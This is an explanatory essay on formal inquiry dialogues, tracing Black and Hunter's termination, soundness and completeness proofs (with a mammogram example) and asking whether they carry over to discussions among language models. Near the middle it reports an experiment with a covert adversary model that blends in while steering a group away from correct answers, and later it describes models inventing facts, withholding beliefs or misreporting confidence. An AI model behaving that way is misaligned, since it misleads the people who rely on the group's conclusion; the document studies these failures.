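# What Proofs About Inquiry Dialogues Guarantee When AI Systems Reason Together

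## What an inquiry dialogue is and how it is modelled

An inquiry dialogue is a conversation under fixed rules in which the participants combine what they know to find out whether a claim holds. Usually none of them could settle the claim alone. For example, a doctor may know the treatment guidelines while a nurse knows the patient, or one program may store the guidelines while another stores the patient's record. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs that interact with one another, have been building formal models of such conversations since about 2000. Making the rules exact allows researchers to prove things about every conversation that follows them, such as that it will end.

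### Inquiry among the types of dialogue

The term comes from the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) sorted conversations by the situation that gives rise to them, the goal that the participants share, and what each participant is after individually. They arrived at six types. Negotiation and eristic dialogue (roughly, quarrelling) can be left aside. The other four are easier to mix up, and Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, set them out like this:

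| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Each participant's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Growth of knowledge and agreement | Find a proof or destroy one |
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Deliberation | Need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Spread knowledge, reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |

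An inquiry starts from an open problem, whereas a persuasion dialogue starts from a disagreement in which each side has a thesis to defend. In an information-seeking dialogue, knowledge flows in one direction, as when a tourist asks a shopkeeper the way to the station. Deliberation, like inquiry, starts from an open problem, but a practical one about what to do. It can end without general agreement, because someone in authority may decide. An inquiry succeeds only if all the participants accept the same conclusion.

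Inquiry also has a high standard of proof. In scientific inquiry, which Walton (2013) gave as the model case, the aim is to establish a hypothesis so firmly that nobody will have to retract it later, although retraction is always possible in principle.

Walton calls these types normative models, meaning ideals that real conversations need not match exactly. Real conversations also often move between types. A group deliberating about whether to build a nuclear reactor may stop to ask experts whether reactors are safe, and then go back to deliberating. The boundaries between types are not always sharp either. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) counts a consultation among medical experts as an inquiry even though it ends in a recommendation to run certain tests, on the grounds that the experts are arguing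 for or against a recommendation, not trying to steer a decision their own way.

Walton and Krabbe never defined inquiry formally, and "find a proof" doesn't specify what counts as a proof. The doctoral thesis *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (Black, 2006) gives two definitions, each with its own kind of dialogue. A proof may be an argument for the claim, or it may be an argument together with everything that can be said against it and in its defence.

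### Beliefs, arguments and defeat

Black and Hunter developed these ideas into a full system for two software agents in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* (2009). They chose two agents for simplicity and expected the system to extend easily to larger groups, where agents would speak in a fixed order and send every move to everyone.

Each agent has a belief base, a finite private set of facts and rules that may contradict one another. "Belief" is a technical term here for an entry in a program's store. Each entry is a pair (φ, L), where φ is either a fact, such as *a* or *not-a*, or a rule, such as *a and b → c*. L is the preference level, a whole number from 1 upwards, and a lower number means a more trusted entry. In medicine the level might reflect the source, so that an entry from an established clinical guideline gets a lower number than one from a small trial. Every entry is defeasible, which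 means that new information can overturn what follows from it.

An argument consists of a support and a claim. The support is a set of beliefs from which the claim can be derived by applying rules to facts. The set must not yield a contradiction, and every belief in it must be needed to derive the claim. One argument attacks another if its claim negates the other's claim or the claim of a smaller argument inside the other.

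Whether an attack succeeds depends on preference levels, where a lower number means more preferred. An argument is only as strong as its weakest part, so its level is the highest number in its support. An attacker is a proper defeater if its level is lower than that of the part it attacks, and a blocking defeater if the two levels are equal.

Since a defeater may have defeaters of its own, the system arranges the arguments in a dialectical tree. The argument in question is the root, its defeaters are its children, their defeaters are the grandchildren, and so on. The system then marks each node as defeated or undefeated, working up from the leaves. A leaf is undefeated, and any other node is undefeated only if all its children are defeated. A claim is warranted if the root of its tree is undefeated.

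Black and Hunter stop this from going in circles with restrictions taken from Defeasible Logic Programming, a formalism by Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari. Along any path down the tree, an argument may not repeat an earlier one or a part of it, arguments on the same side must be consistent with each other, and only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater.

In one of their abstract examples, an agent holds *a*, *not-a* and *d* at level 1 and *b* at level 2. It also holds the rules *a → c* (level 3), *b → not-c* (level 2), *d → not-b* (level 1) and *not-a → not-b* (level 1). The question is whether *c* is warranted.

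The argument for *c* uses *a* and has level 3. The argument for *not-c* uses *b* and has level 2, so it defeats the argument for *c*. But the argument from *d* to *not-b* has level 1 and defeats the argument for *not-c*, so the argument for *c* stands on this branch. (The agent could also derive *not-b* from *not-a*, but it would then be defending *c* with *not-a*, although the argument for *c* depends on *a*.) On another branch, the fact *not-a* attacks the fact *a* inside the argument for *c*. Both facts have level 1, so *not-a* is a blocking defeater. The only available reply is *a* itself, which is a repetition and no stronger than *not-a*. The argument for *c*, which is the root, is therefore defeated, and *c* is not warranted.

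### Moves, protocol and strategy

A single agent could do all of this in private. To let two agents do it together, Black and Hunter gave them three moves: open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, and close a dialogue. Each agent also has a commitment store, a public record of all the beliefs that support the arguments it has asserted. Once a belief is in the store, the other agent may use it too. Agents have no move for retracting anything, so the stores only grow. A conclusion can still change, because a new argument may defeat an old one.

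In an argument inquiry dialogue, the two agents build arguments jointly. The topic is a rule, and opening the dialogue creates a list, called the query store, of the rule's conditions and its conclusion. Both agents then try to supply arguments for the items on the list. If one of them holds another rule that leads to an item on the list, it may open a nested argument inquiry on that rule. The outcome is the set of all arguments for listed items that the public record supports. The procedure does not check whether those arguments withstand objections.

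A warrant inquiry dialogue tests whether an argument for a particular fact, its topic, is undefeated. The agents jointly build a dialectical tree whose root is the first argument either of them asserts for the topic. After that, an agent may assert an argument only if it changes the tree. An agent may also open an argument inquiry to look for arguments that neither agent could build alone. Before the tree has a root, the inquiry must concern a rule that leads to the topic. Afterwards, it must concern a rule whose conclusion contradicts something derivable from the public record. The outcome of the dialogue is the root argument if it is undefeated in the finished tree, and otherwise nothing.

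An agent can make a close move at any turn, but a dialogue ends only when both agents make consecutive close moves for it and all the dialogues nested inside it have ended. An agent with nothing to add can therefore offer to close, hear something new, and speak again. Shaheen and colleagues require similar agreement in their game. In their invented consultation, an endocrinologist proposes to stop and a general practitioner agrees, but a psychologist refuses because the others have passed over a suggestion to test for one more hormone.

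The rules described so far make up the protocol, which determines the legal moves at each point in a dialogue. It refers only to public information, so anyone with a transcript can check whether the agents followed it. A protocol usually allows several moves, so an agent also needs a strategy, its own rule for choosing among them. According to Black and Hunter, earlier models of inquiry specified only a protocol, which made it hard to predict a dialogue's outcome. Under one of those protocols, a dialogue could end without producing an argument for the topic even when the two agents' combined beliefs contained one.

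Their own strategy, which they call exhaustive, leaves an agent no discretion:

1. If there is a legal assertion that the agent can construct from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store, it makes one.
2. If there is none, but it holds a rule on which it may legally open an argument inquiry, it opens one.
3. If it can do neither, it closes.

An arbitrary numbering of facts and rules breaks ties. Because an agent can contribute only what it can construct, it cannot make things up or deliberately deceive. The two belief bases therefore completely determine the dialogue, as Black and Hunter wanted for safety-critical settings such as medicine.

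Black and Hunter remark that their warrant inquiries look very similar to the persuasion dialogues modelled by the computer scientist Henry Prakken. Both protocols keep the participants on topic while they build up a structure of arguments and counterarguments. Inquiry differs from persuasion in the agents' strategy, which is how they choose among the legal moves. A participant can therefore obey every rule of an inquiry protocol while holding back whatever would hurt its case.

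### The mammogram example

Black and Hunter illustrate the system with a patient whose general practitioner has referred her to a breast surgeon. The surgeon must decide whether she needs imaging, and of what sort. One agent keeps the patient's record and the other works for the surgeon. Between them they hold five beliefs, which are there for illustration and are not medical advice:

| Agent | Belief | Preference level |
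|---|---|---|
| Patient's | She has breast pain | 1 |
| Patient's | The pain is non-cyclical | 1 |
| Patient's | She is pregnant | 2 |
| Surgeon's | Pain and non-cyclical pain → mammogram | 3 |
| Surgeon's | Pregnancy → no mammogram | 1 |

The patient's agent has facts and no rules, and the surgeon's agent has rules and no facts. Neither can construct an argument about mammograms.

The surgeon's agent opens a warrant inquiry on the claim that the patient should have a mammogram (move 1). The patient's agent has no argument for this claim and no rule to explore, so it closes (move 2). The surgeon's agent has a rule in favour of the mammogram, so it opens an argument inquiry on that rule (move 3). It cannot raise the rule about pregnancy yet, because neither agent has given an argument for the mammogram that this rule could oppose.

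The query store now lists pain, non-cyclical pain and the mammogram. The patient's agent asserts that she has pain (move 4). The surgeon's agent still lacks one of the two conditions and has nothing to assert, so it offers to close the argument inquiry (move 5). The patient's agent then asserts that the pain is non-cyclical (move 6). The surgeon's agent combines both facts with its own rule and asserts the argument for a mammogram (move 7). Both agents then close the argument inquiry (moves 8 and 9).

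The public tree now consists of one undefeated argument. The pregnancy has not come up, because it was not on the query store and the patient's agent has no rule that would make it an objection. The patient's agent has nothing to add, so it closes the main dialogue (move 10). This close comes directly after another, but the two do not match because they concern different dialogues.

The surgeon's agent may now open an argument inquiry on the pregnancy rule, because its conclusion contradicts something on the record (move 11). The patient's agent asserts that the patient is pregnant (move 12), and the surgeon's agent asserts the argument against a mammogram (move 13). Both agents close the argument inquiry (moves 14 and 15) and then the main dialogue (moves 16 and 17).

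The argument for the mammogram rests on beliefs at levels 1, 1 and 3, so its level is 3. The argument from pregnancy rests on beliefs at levels 2 and 1, so its level is 2. An argument with a lower level is stronger, so the argument from pregnancy is a proper defeater, and the argument for the mammogram is too weak to defeat it in return. The root argument is therefore defeated, and the outcome is empty. The agents have established only that the claim "she should have a mammogram" is not warranted. The claim that she should *not* have one would be the topic of a separate dialogue.

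The surgeon's agent put forward both the argument and the argument that defeated it. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, identify this as a difference between inquiry and persuasion. In models of persuasion, a participant cannot attack its own argument, and each participant builds its arguments alone. An inquiry needs to allow self-attack and joint construction, and the mammogram dialogue depends on both. Although its topic sounds like a decision, the agents only settle whether one claim stands, given what they hold, and do not choose between courses of action. Black and Hunter suggest that if the purpose were to choose between a mammogram and an ultrasound, it might be better to treat arguments for different actions as conflicting even where neither claim negates the other.

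### The union benchmark

Black and Hunter judge whether a dialogue has reached the right outcome by comparing it with the conclusion that a single reasoner would reach if it held both agents' beliefs. This conclusion is the union benchmark. In the mammogram case, a reasoner with all five beliefs would build the same two-argument tree and reject the same claim.

Black and Hunter concede that agents should sometimes just hand over all their beliefs and let one of them do the reasoning. They give two reasons for using a dialogue instead. The first is privacy, since a patient's record contains much that a surgeon deciding about imaging should not see. The second is that two large belief bases may take too many resources to transmit. The protocol limits disclosure to what could bear on the topic. The example is too small to show any reduction in what is shared, since all five beliefs become public.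 But if the patient's record had also contained an address or an old knee injury, no legal move in this dialogue would have disclosed them.

The benchmark is ideal only in a limited sense. It treats the agents as equally expert, even when they are not. Black and Hunter give the example of a medical student discussing a diagnosis with a consultant, where the best outcome may be whatever the consultant would conclude without the student's beliefs. The benchmark also does not depend on whether the agents' beliefs are true.

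Black and Hunter prove three guarantees for every dialogue in which both agents follow the exhaustive strategy. Termination means that the dialogue ends after finitely many moves. Soundness means that the union benchmark supports whatever the dialogue concludes. Completeness means that the dialogue concludes whatever the union benchmark supports on the question, although for warrant inquiry the proof covers only the argument that ends up at the root.

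### Truthful and thorough participants

*Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2012) identifies two properties of behaviour that can serve the same purpose as the exhaustive strategy's precise procedure. It uses a different formalism, in which arguments rest on assumptions and attacks target those assumptions.

In their definition, a truthful agent utters only rules, assumptions and objections that it holds. The agents in the mammogram example also draw on what the other has put on record. To cover both systems, we can say that a truthful participant asserts only what it believes or can derive from its beliefs and the public record. Truthfulness concerns whether assertions match beliefs, so an agent is still truthful when it asserts a false entry from its belief base.

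Fan and Toni call an agent thorough if it never passes while the protocol still allows it a truthful contribution. In the mammogram dialogue, a thorough agent never closes while it still has a relevant truthful move to make. If the surgeon's agent had closed at move 11 without sharing the pregnancy rule, all its assertions would still have been truthful, but it would not have been thorough. Thoroughness rules out stopping early but, unlike the exhaustive strategy, does not dictate which contribution comes next.

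Fan and Toni take their example from the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury must decide whether a boy is guilty of murder. Two witnesses have testified against him. One juror knows that the second witness contradicts the first, and accepts that poor eyesight would discredit the second, but does not know that this witness has poor eyesight. Another juror knows about the eyesight but has no rule linking it to the witness's credibility. Neither can clear the boy alone, but together they do so in 16 utterances, the last two of which are passes. The second juror also knows that one witness is blonde and the other is poor. These facts never come out, but a thorough dialogue need not include them because they don't bear on the verdict.

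### Why the question now concerns language models

The agents in these models are programs with explicit belief bases. Large language models have no explicit belief bases, but they can hold discussions in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to ask whether the older theory could govern those discussions. In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues proposed that people and language models should reason together in inquiry dialogues, so that the models' decisions take account of human values. In one of their examples, an assistant offers a choice between beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant learns an ethical preference that a list of budget and weather requirements did not contain, and it can use this preference again.

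They also found little formal work to build on, since most research had gone into persuasion. They named Black and Hunter as a notable exception, with an inquiry model that has soundness and completeness results. They wrote that such results assume participants are honest and submit everything the protocol permits, which they considered reasonable because the aim is collaborative. They did doubt the models' ability, because the models of 2024 struggled to distinguish similar patterns of argument, recognise which critical question an argument was answering, and keep track of a long conversation.

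Those were limits of models that are now two years old, and researchers have since begun to build some of the components. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which a language model proposes arguments and a deterministic program works out which of them stand. They say these systems still need dialogue protocols that settle who begins, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses Prakken's rules to determine which types of reply are allowed to each sentence, and has language models write the candidate replies, but for persuasion rather than inquiry. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026), a council of language models exchanges moves of distinct types, such as conceding a point, challenging one or proposing an answer.

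None of this makes the agents honest or exhaustive. For Black and Hunter's agents, these properties are hardly assumptions, because the strategy is a fixed function and an agent running it cannot deviate from it. A language model is given an instruction, which it may not follow and which may itself be bad. The experiments in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* include a covert adversary, a model instructed to challenge any defence of the correct answer, concede to its allies and vary its reasoning to blend in. It does this with the same concessions, challenges and proposals that the other participants use.

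## Termination: when a discussion is certain to end

Termination looks the easiest of Black and Hunter's three guarantees to obtain, because it requires only that a dialogue end, whatever it concludes, if anything. Even so, their proof depends on several premises about the agents, and language models do not obviously satisfy any of them.

### Why Black and Hunter's agents run out of moves

Black and Hunter prove termination by showing that the agents can make only finitely many assertions and openings. Each agent starts with a finite belief base, and the public record contains only beliefs that one of them already held, so they can construct only finitely many arguments. An agent may open an argument inquiry only on a rule it holds, so the number of possible openings is also finite. The protocol forbids both agents to repeat any assertion or opening that either has already made, so they eventually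 run out. The exhaustive strategy then makes them both close, which ends the dialogue.

The termination guarantee assumes that agents assert only what they can derive, but the protocol does not require this. In an argument inquiry, the protocol allows any new argument for an item on the query store, and there are infinitely many of those because preference levels have no upper limit. An agent could legally assert *a* at level 1, then at level 2, and so on forever. Only the strategy prevents this, by limiting the agent to arguments it can derive from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. Checking that every move so far was legal therefore does not establish that the dialogue will end.

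Agents may repeat close moves, but the number of closes is still limited. When one agent offers to close, the other either answers with a matching close, which ends the current dialogue, or declines by making an assertion or an opening, and only finitely many of those are available. Suppose the agents make N assertions and openings in total. At most N closes are declined, because each declined close is followed by a different assertion or opening. At most 2N closes belong to matching pairs, because each opening starts one dialogue and one pair ends it. The exchange therefore has at most 4N moves. The mammogram dialogue had 17 moves: five assertions, three openings, three declined closes and three matching pairs of closes.

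N can be very large. For example, a conclusion might come at the end of a chain of ten steps, where each step can rest on either of two facts, each with its own rule. Together with the starting fact, that makes 41 beliefs. An argument for the conclusion uses one of the two facts and its rule at each step, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arguments. With 20 steps, there are 81 beliefs and more than a million arguments.

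Black and Hunter's strategy requires agents in an argument inquiry to assert every one of these arguments, even after all the beliefs involved have become public. Most of those assertions add no belief to the record, so they cannot change the outcome, which depends only on which beliefs are on record. (One of Black and Hunter's worked examples leaves out such an assertion. The record at the end supports two arguments for the goal, but the agents have asserted only one.) If the rules for argument inquiry excluded assertions that add no belief, there could never be more assertions than beliefs.

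### Short dialogues with expensive moves

The same gap between a loose bound and a tight one appears in earlier work on a different system. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) describes a simple inquiry protocol for two agents. One agent asserts a rule *q → p*, where *p* is the claim in question. The other may accept the rule or challenge it, and if it is challenged, the first agent must give its support for the rule. The second agent then supplies *q*, or a rule that leads to *q*, and they continue this way until they have a complete argument or one of them has nothing to offer. The agents may not repeat themselves.

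The agents can differ in how carefully they check a proposition before they assert it or accept it. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003), in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, distinguished these attitudes:

| What the agent requires of a proposition | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
|---|---|---|
| There is an argument for it | Confident | Credulous |
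| There is an argument for it and no stronger argument for its negation | Careful | Cautious |
| There is an argument for it that survives all attacks on its premises | Thoughtful | Skeptical |

Inquiries under this protocol always end, whatever attitudes the agents have. A general counting argument, like Black and Hunter's, gives a bound on the number of moves that grows exponentially with the number of beliefs, because an agent might assert any subset of them. Parsons and colleagues analyzed the inquiry protocol step by step and found a bound proportional to the number of beliefs. With 20 beliefs between the agents, the first bound is about a million moves and the second is a small multiple of 20.

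The attitudes do affect how much work each move takes. To find an argument for a claim, an agent must search for a consistent subset of its beliefs and check that the claim is true in every situation where those beliefs are true. Parsons and colleagues showed that this problem is complete for a complexity class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Finding out whether anything undermines a given argument is equally hard. Thoughtful and skeptical agents must do both, then look for arguments that undermine the underminers. Parsons and colleagues concluded that a direct implementation would be intractable. The difficulty comes from using full propositional logic. A more restricted language of simple rules would make proofs much faster to find, though it could express less. With full propositional logic, even a dialogue proven to end within 50 moves may take too long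 to finish in practice, because a single move can take that long.

Attitudes also affect what the agents end up believing. A credulous agent will accept *p* from the other agent even if it has a stronger argument for *not-p*. An agent that is both confident and skeptical may assert something it would reject from another agent. Parsons and colleagues argue that an agent short of time might reasonably assert what seems plausible and check it only when challenged.

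### Ending without an answer

A dialogue can also end too soon. Parsons and colleagues describe a case where one agent holds the rules *q → p* and *r → p*, and the other holds the fact *r*. Together they can prove *p*. But if the first agent happens to begin with *q → p*, the second has nothing to say about *q*, and the inquiry fails. Strict turn-taking causes a similar failure. If one agent holds *q → p* and the other holds both *r → q* and *r*, the second agent must supply two steps in a row, but the protocol allows it only one.

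The 2003 paper fixes both examples with a protocol that lets an agent offer all its relevant rules at once and pass when it has none. Two passes in a row end the dialogue. Under this protocol, the agents can still miss a proof if the agent with the crucial step cannot contribute it at the right point.

In the extreme case, two agents can end an inquiry immediately after opening it, without contributing anything, because a close is always legal under Black and Hunter's protocol. If the agents in the mammogram example had done this, the dialogue would have lasted three moves and had an empty outcome. The full 17-move dialogue also had an empty outcome, so someone who saw only the outcomes could not tell a thorough inquiry that rejected the mammogram from one in which nobody said anything.

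### Discussions that go on forever

Without suitable restrictions, participants can keep a dialogue going indefinitely. Parsons and colleagues pointed out that an earlier protocol allowed an agent to interrupt with a question about any formula. There are infinitely many formulas, so two agents could ask questions forever without repeating one.

Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues (2018) collected further examples in *Automata for Infinite Argumentation Structures*. One is stonewalling, which they took from earlier work on uncooperative dialogue. A proponent asserts α, and an opponent objects with β. The proponent replies that either β is false or it does not count against α. If the opponent tries a different objection, λ, the proponent says the same about λ, and can answer any further objection this way. The proponent is making essentially the same move every time, but a ban on identical moves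 would not exclude it because each reply is about a new objection. When both sides stonewall, the result is a quarrel, which in practice ends when one of them gets tired and gives in.

Participants need not be stubborn for this to happen. In another example, three agents each own one resource and each propose a swap to one of the others. Each agent then receives an offer it prefers to the one it made, so it withdraws its own offer to accept. Because all three do this, the better offers disappear. Each agent is back where it started, and its only sensible move is to repeat its original offer. Each agent sees only its own messages, so none can see the whole cycle.

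Even fully cooperative components can get into a loop if they keep receiving new facts. Baroni and colleagues describe an office in which Brian turns off the light and leaves without his phone. The camera does not work in the dark, so the system relies on the phone, infers that Brian is in the room and turns on the light. The camera now shows an empty room, so the system turns the light off, and the cycle starts again. Every moment adds a new fact about that moment, so the stock of beliefs is never complete.

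Most dialogue protocols avoid these problems by limiting the dialogue to two participants, who both see every move and accept some rule against repetition. Baroni and colleagues argue that this does not work for more open systems. They cite a proof about systems in which any number of agents may take part, each acting independently and at its own pace, with no constraints on who communicates with whom. The proof shows that no algorithm can guarantee that such a system will settle on which arguments stand regardless of its starting state.

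### The premises applied to language models

Language models have no belief base to exhaust. A model can write only finitely many different messages, because its vocabulary and the length of a message are both limited. A termination proof that relied on this limit would be valid but of no practical use, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 fragments. Models that can search the web or run programs also receive new information during the discussion, as the lighting system does.

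A ban on repetition is hard to enforce for a similar reason. A model can repeat a point in different words, which a check for identical text will miss, so the system needs a test for whether two sentences mean the same thing. The discussion can continue indefinitely if the test fails to recognize reworded repeats, and new points will be blocked if it treats sentences that are only similar as the same.

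A model is also not limited to claims it can derive. It can answer an objection with an invented fact, then answer an objection to that fact with another invented fact. Black and Hunter's proof depends on their agents being unable to do this.

Finally, a model has to detect when it has nothing left to contribute. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists repeated steps, premature endings and unawareness of the stopping conditions as separate kinds of failure in systems built from several language models. Repeated steps and missed stopping conditions can keep a dialogue from ending, while a premature ending can leave out something that matters.

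Letting one participant decide when a discussion ends does not guarantee that it will end. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a dialogue in which a program explains its decisions to a person until the person signals that they understand. In the formal model, the person has a finite knowledge base and gives this signal after running out of questions and counterarguments, but a real person, or a language model in the same role, might always think of another question.

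The simplest remedy is a fixed limit on the number of moves. A program can count moves without understanding them, so the limit guarantees termination for any participants, including hostile ones. However, completeness is no longer guaranteed, because the discussion may end before someone has made a decisive point.

The size of the budget can change the outcome of the mammogram dialogue. The agents assert the argument for a mammogram at move 7 and the argument against it at move 13. If a budget stopped the dialogue after any move from 7 to 12, the only argument on record would be the one in favour. It would be undefeated, so the result would be that the patient should have the mammogram, contrary to the union benchmark. A budget of six moves or fewer would give the same empty outcome as the full dialogue, but only because the agents had not yet constructed any argument about mammograms.

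In this case, a dialogue that stops early loses soundness as well as completeness. Any warrant inquiry carries this risk, because the next argument might defeat the current conclusion. Argument inquiries are safer to interrupt. An interrupted one may be missing some arguments, but the agents' combined beliefs support every argument it has found.

### What an interrupted dialogue is worth

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished justified beliefs from warranted propositions, and Baroni and colleagues apply this distinction to argumentation. A belief is justified at some stage of reasoning if the reasoning up to then is correct, even if later reasoning will require giving it up. A proposition is warranted if an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and resources would ultimately believe it. An interrupted dialogue can at best provide justification. Baroni and colleagues call the finite view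 of an argument a "snapshot" because someone might always raise a further challenge.

In *Representing Epistemic Uncertainty by Means of Dialectical Argumentation* (2001), Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons compared a snapshot of a debate, meaning its state at a given moment, with its position in the long run. They proved a result, modelled on statistical hypothesis testing, that limits the probability that the snapshot is misleading, provided that relevant new information is sufficiently unlikely to turn up later. Experts might be able to estimate that likelihood for a scientific question, but it is less clear how anyone would do so for a discussion among language models, where the next message could contain almost anything.

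A discussion can also stop once no further information could change its verdict. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-Based Inquiry* (Daphne Odekerken, AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex, 2020) calls such a verdict stable. Checking stability exactly can take too long, so the paper presents a faster method that recognises many stable verdicts and never declares an unstable one stable. The Dutch police have used the method for inquiries into fraud.

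After move 7 of the mammogram dialogue, the verdict is not stable, because the pregnancy would overturn it. The final verdict is stable if no information beyond the five beliefs can emerge. But suppose a test might show that the patient is not pregnant, and that this result would have level 1. It would defeat the level-2 belief that she is pregnant, and the argument for the mammogram would stand again. Checking stability therefore requires specifying what information could still emerge. This is feasible for an inquiry with a fixed set of questions, but not for an open-ended discussion.

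Many recent systems give arguments degrees of strength instead of marking them as defeated or undefeated. Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) define several properties for such dialogues in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*. They represent a dialogue as a sequence of graphs. Each argument has an initial strength, which is raised by supporting arguments and lowered by attacking ones to give a final strength. A threshold chosen to suit the application determines which arguments count as credible.

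A set of arguments is safe if all of them meet the threshold at every stage, and live if all of them meet it at the last stage. It oscillates if every argument in it crosses the threshold at least once. Fairness concerns whether the arguments have equal chances of becoming credible. Its strictest form requires that if one argument is credible throughout, all of them are. Graded versions measure how evenly the credible stages are spread across the arguments. These properties describe arguments rather than participants, so a dialogue can be fair in this sense even if only one participant speaks.

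These names come from the study of concurrent programs, where liveness means that something good eventually happens. Ganguly and colleagues assume that there is a last stage, so their version cannot help to show that a dialogue will end, but it can describe how settled a verdict was when the dialogue stopped. In their example, which has three stages and a threshold of 0.1, one argument falls below the threshold at the second stage and is above it at the third, so stopping one stage earlier would have reversed its verdict.

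It is difficult to guarantee any of these properties in advance. Ganguly and colleagues can do so only in simple cases, such as when new arguments neither support nor attack the existing ones. They show that steadily increasing one argument's strength can first help another argument and then harm it, so even the direction of a future change may be hard to predict.

These measures are more useful for examining a dialogue after it has ended. If an argument kept crossing the threshold, the verdict on it may have depended on when the dialogue stopped. The absence of oscillation is weaker evidence. In a dialogue with only one stage, every live argument is automatically safe and none can oscillate, so a group that stops after its first contribution will always appear to have settled.

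## Soundness: what the conclusions are guaranteed to follow from

A dialogue is sound if the union benchmark supports whatever it concludes. Black and Hunter prove soundness for both of their kinds of inquiry. The proof for argument inquiry assumes only that the agents are truthful, while the proof for warrant inquiry also assumes that they are thorough, because something an agent leaves out might have overturned the conclusion.

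### Argument inquiry needs only truthful agents

The outcome of an argument inquiry is a set of arguments. The inquiry is sound if the union of the two belief bases supports every argument in that set. Black and Hunter prove this in three steps:

1. An agent asserts an argument only if it can construct it from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitment store. The exhaustive strategy requires this.
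2. It follows that the public record never contains a belief from outside the union. Both commitment stores start empty, and they grow only when an agent asserts an argument and so adds its support to the record. Each belief in the support comes either from the speaker's belief base or from the other agent's store, and whatever is in that store came from one of the belief bases earlier on.
3. Any argument that a set of beliefs supports is also supported by every larger set that contains it. A support must yield the claim, contain no contradiction and include nothing superfluous. These conditions concern only the support itself, so extra beliefs elsewhere make no difference.

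The outcome consists of arguments built from the record, and the record lies inside the union, so the union supports them all.

The proof uses very little of the exhaustive strategy. It holds whatever order the agents move in and whether or not they say everything they could. It works for any truthful agents, but a single invented belief is enough to break the second step.

The guarantee is correspondingly weak. It establishes that an argument exists, and an argument may exist for each side of a question. In the mammogram dialogue, two nested inquiries, both sound, produced one argument for the mammogram and one against it.

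### How an omission makes a warrant inquiry unsound

The outcome of a warrant inquiry is either the root argument or nothing. The inquiry is sound if any root argument it returns would also be undefeated in the tree that a single reasoner with all the agents' beliefs would build for it. An inquiry that returns nothing is therefore sound, even if the two agents close it immediately after opening it.

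Soundness is harder to guarantee when the outcome is not empty, because an argument is undefeated only if no successful objection to it exists. Its status therefore depends on what is missing from the record as well as what is in it.

Suppose the mammogram dialogue runs as before until move 11, when the surgeon's agent opens an inquiry on the rule about pregnancy. This time, the patient's agent closes the inquiry instead of asserting that the patient is pregnant. The surgeon's agent has the rule but not the fact, so it can assert nothing and closes the inquiry too. Both agents then close the main dialogue, which ends after 15 moves. The record contains two facts about pain and the rule that leads from them to a mammogram. The argument for the mammogram faces no objection, as when a limit on moves stops the dialogue early, so the outcome is that the patient should have one.

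Every assertion in this dialogue was truthful and every move was legal, but the dialogue is unsound because a reasoner with all five beliefs would reject the mammogram. This could not happen in deductive logic, where a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Any conclusion supported by a truthful but partial record would also be supported by the full set of premises. In defeasible reasoning, an added premise can defeat a conclusion that the earlier premises supported.

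Black and Hunter therefore need a longer proof for warrant inquiry. They show that the agents build the same tree that the union would produce for the same root. The three steps above establish that the agents' tree contains nothing extra. The proof that nothing is missing relies on the exhaustive strategy. That part of the proof is a completeness result, and soundness for warrant inquiry depends on it.

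An omission can also leave a dialogue sound but incomplete. If an agent withholds a reply to an objection, the dialogue may reject a claim that the union supports.

Misreporting a preference level can have the same effect as silence. Suppose the patient's agent does report the pregnancy, but at level 4 instead of level 2. The argument against the mammogram then has level 4 and is too weak to defeat the level 3 argument for it. Agents therefore have to report truthfully both what they believe and how much they trust each belief. This is hard for a language model, which expresses confidence in words if at all.

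A reader also cannot detect the omission from the transcript. Suppose a different patient is not pregnant, and that patient's agent holds only the two facts about pain. If both agents follow the exhaustive strategy, they make the same 15 moves, and this time the outcome is sound. So a transcript that shows the agents obeyed the protocol still cannot show that a warrant inquiry was sound. The reader would have to inspect the belief bases or have some other reason to think the agents were thorough.

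Black and Hunter's result holds however the beliefs are divided between the agents. They describe two other systems with comparable results that need further assumptions. One requires that some agent be able to construct each argument alone, and the other requires that all the agents share the same rules. The mammogram case meets neither condition.

### Sound conclusions can be false

Soundness relates a conclusion to the participants' beliefs, and those beliefs may be wrong. If every participant holds the same falsehood, a sound dialogue will return it. A sound conclusion can also be false when all the beliefs are true, if nobody knows about an exception. If neither agent had known about the pregnancy, they would have recommended the mammogram, and the dialogue would still have been sound.

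When only one participant is mistaken, another that holds a more trusted contrary belief may be able to correct it. How much a group gains from pooling its beliefs therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares four language models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the questions. If those four models held an inquiry into one of these questions, none would have an objection to raise unless it could derive one from its other beliefs.

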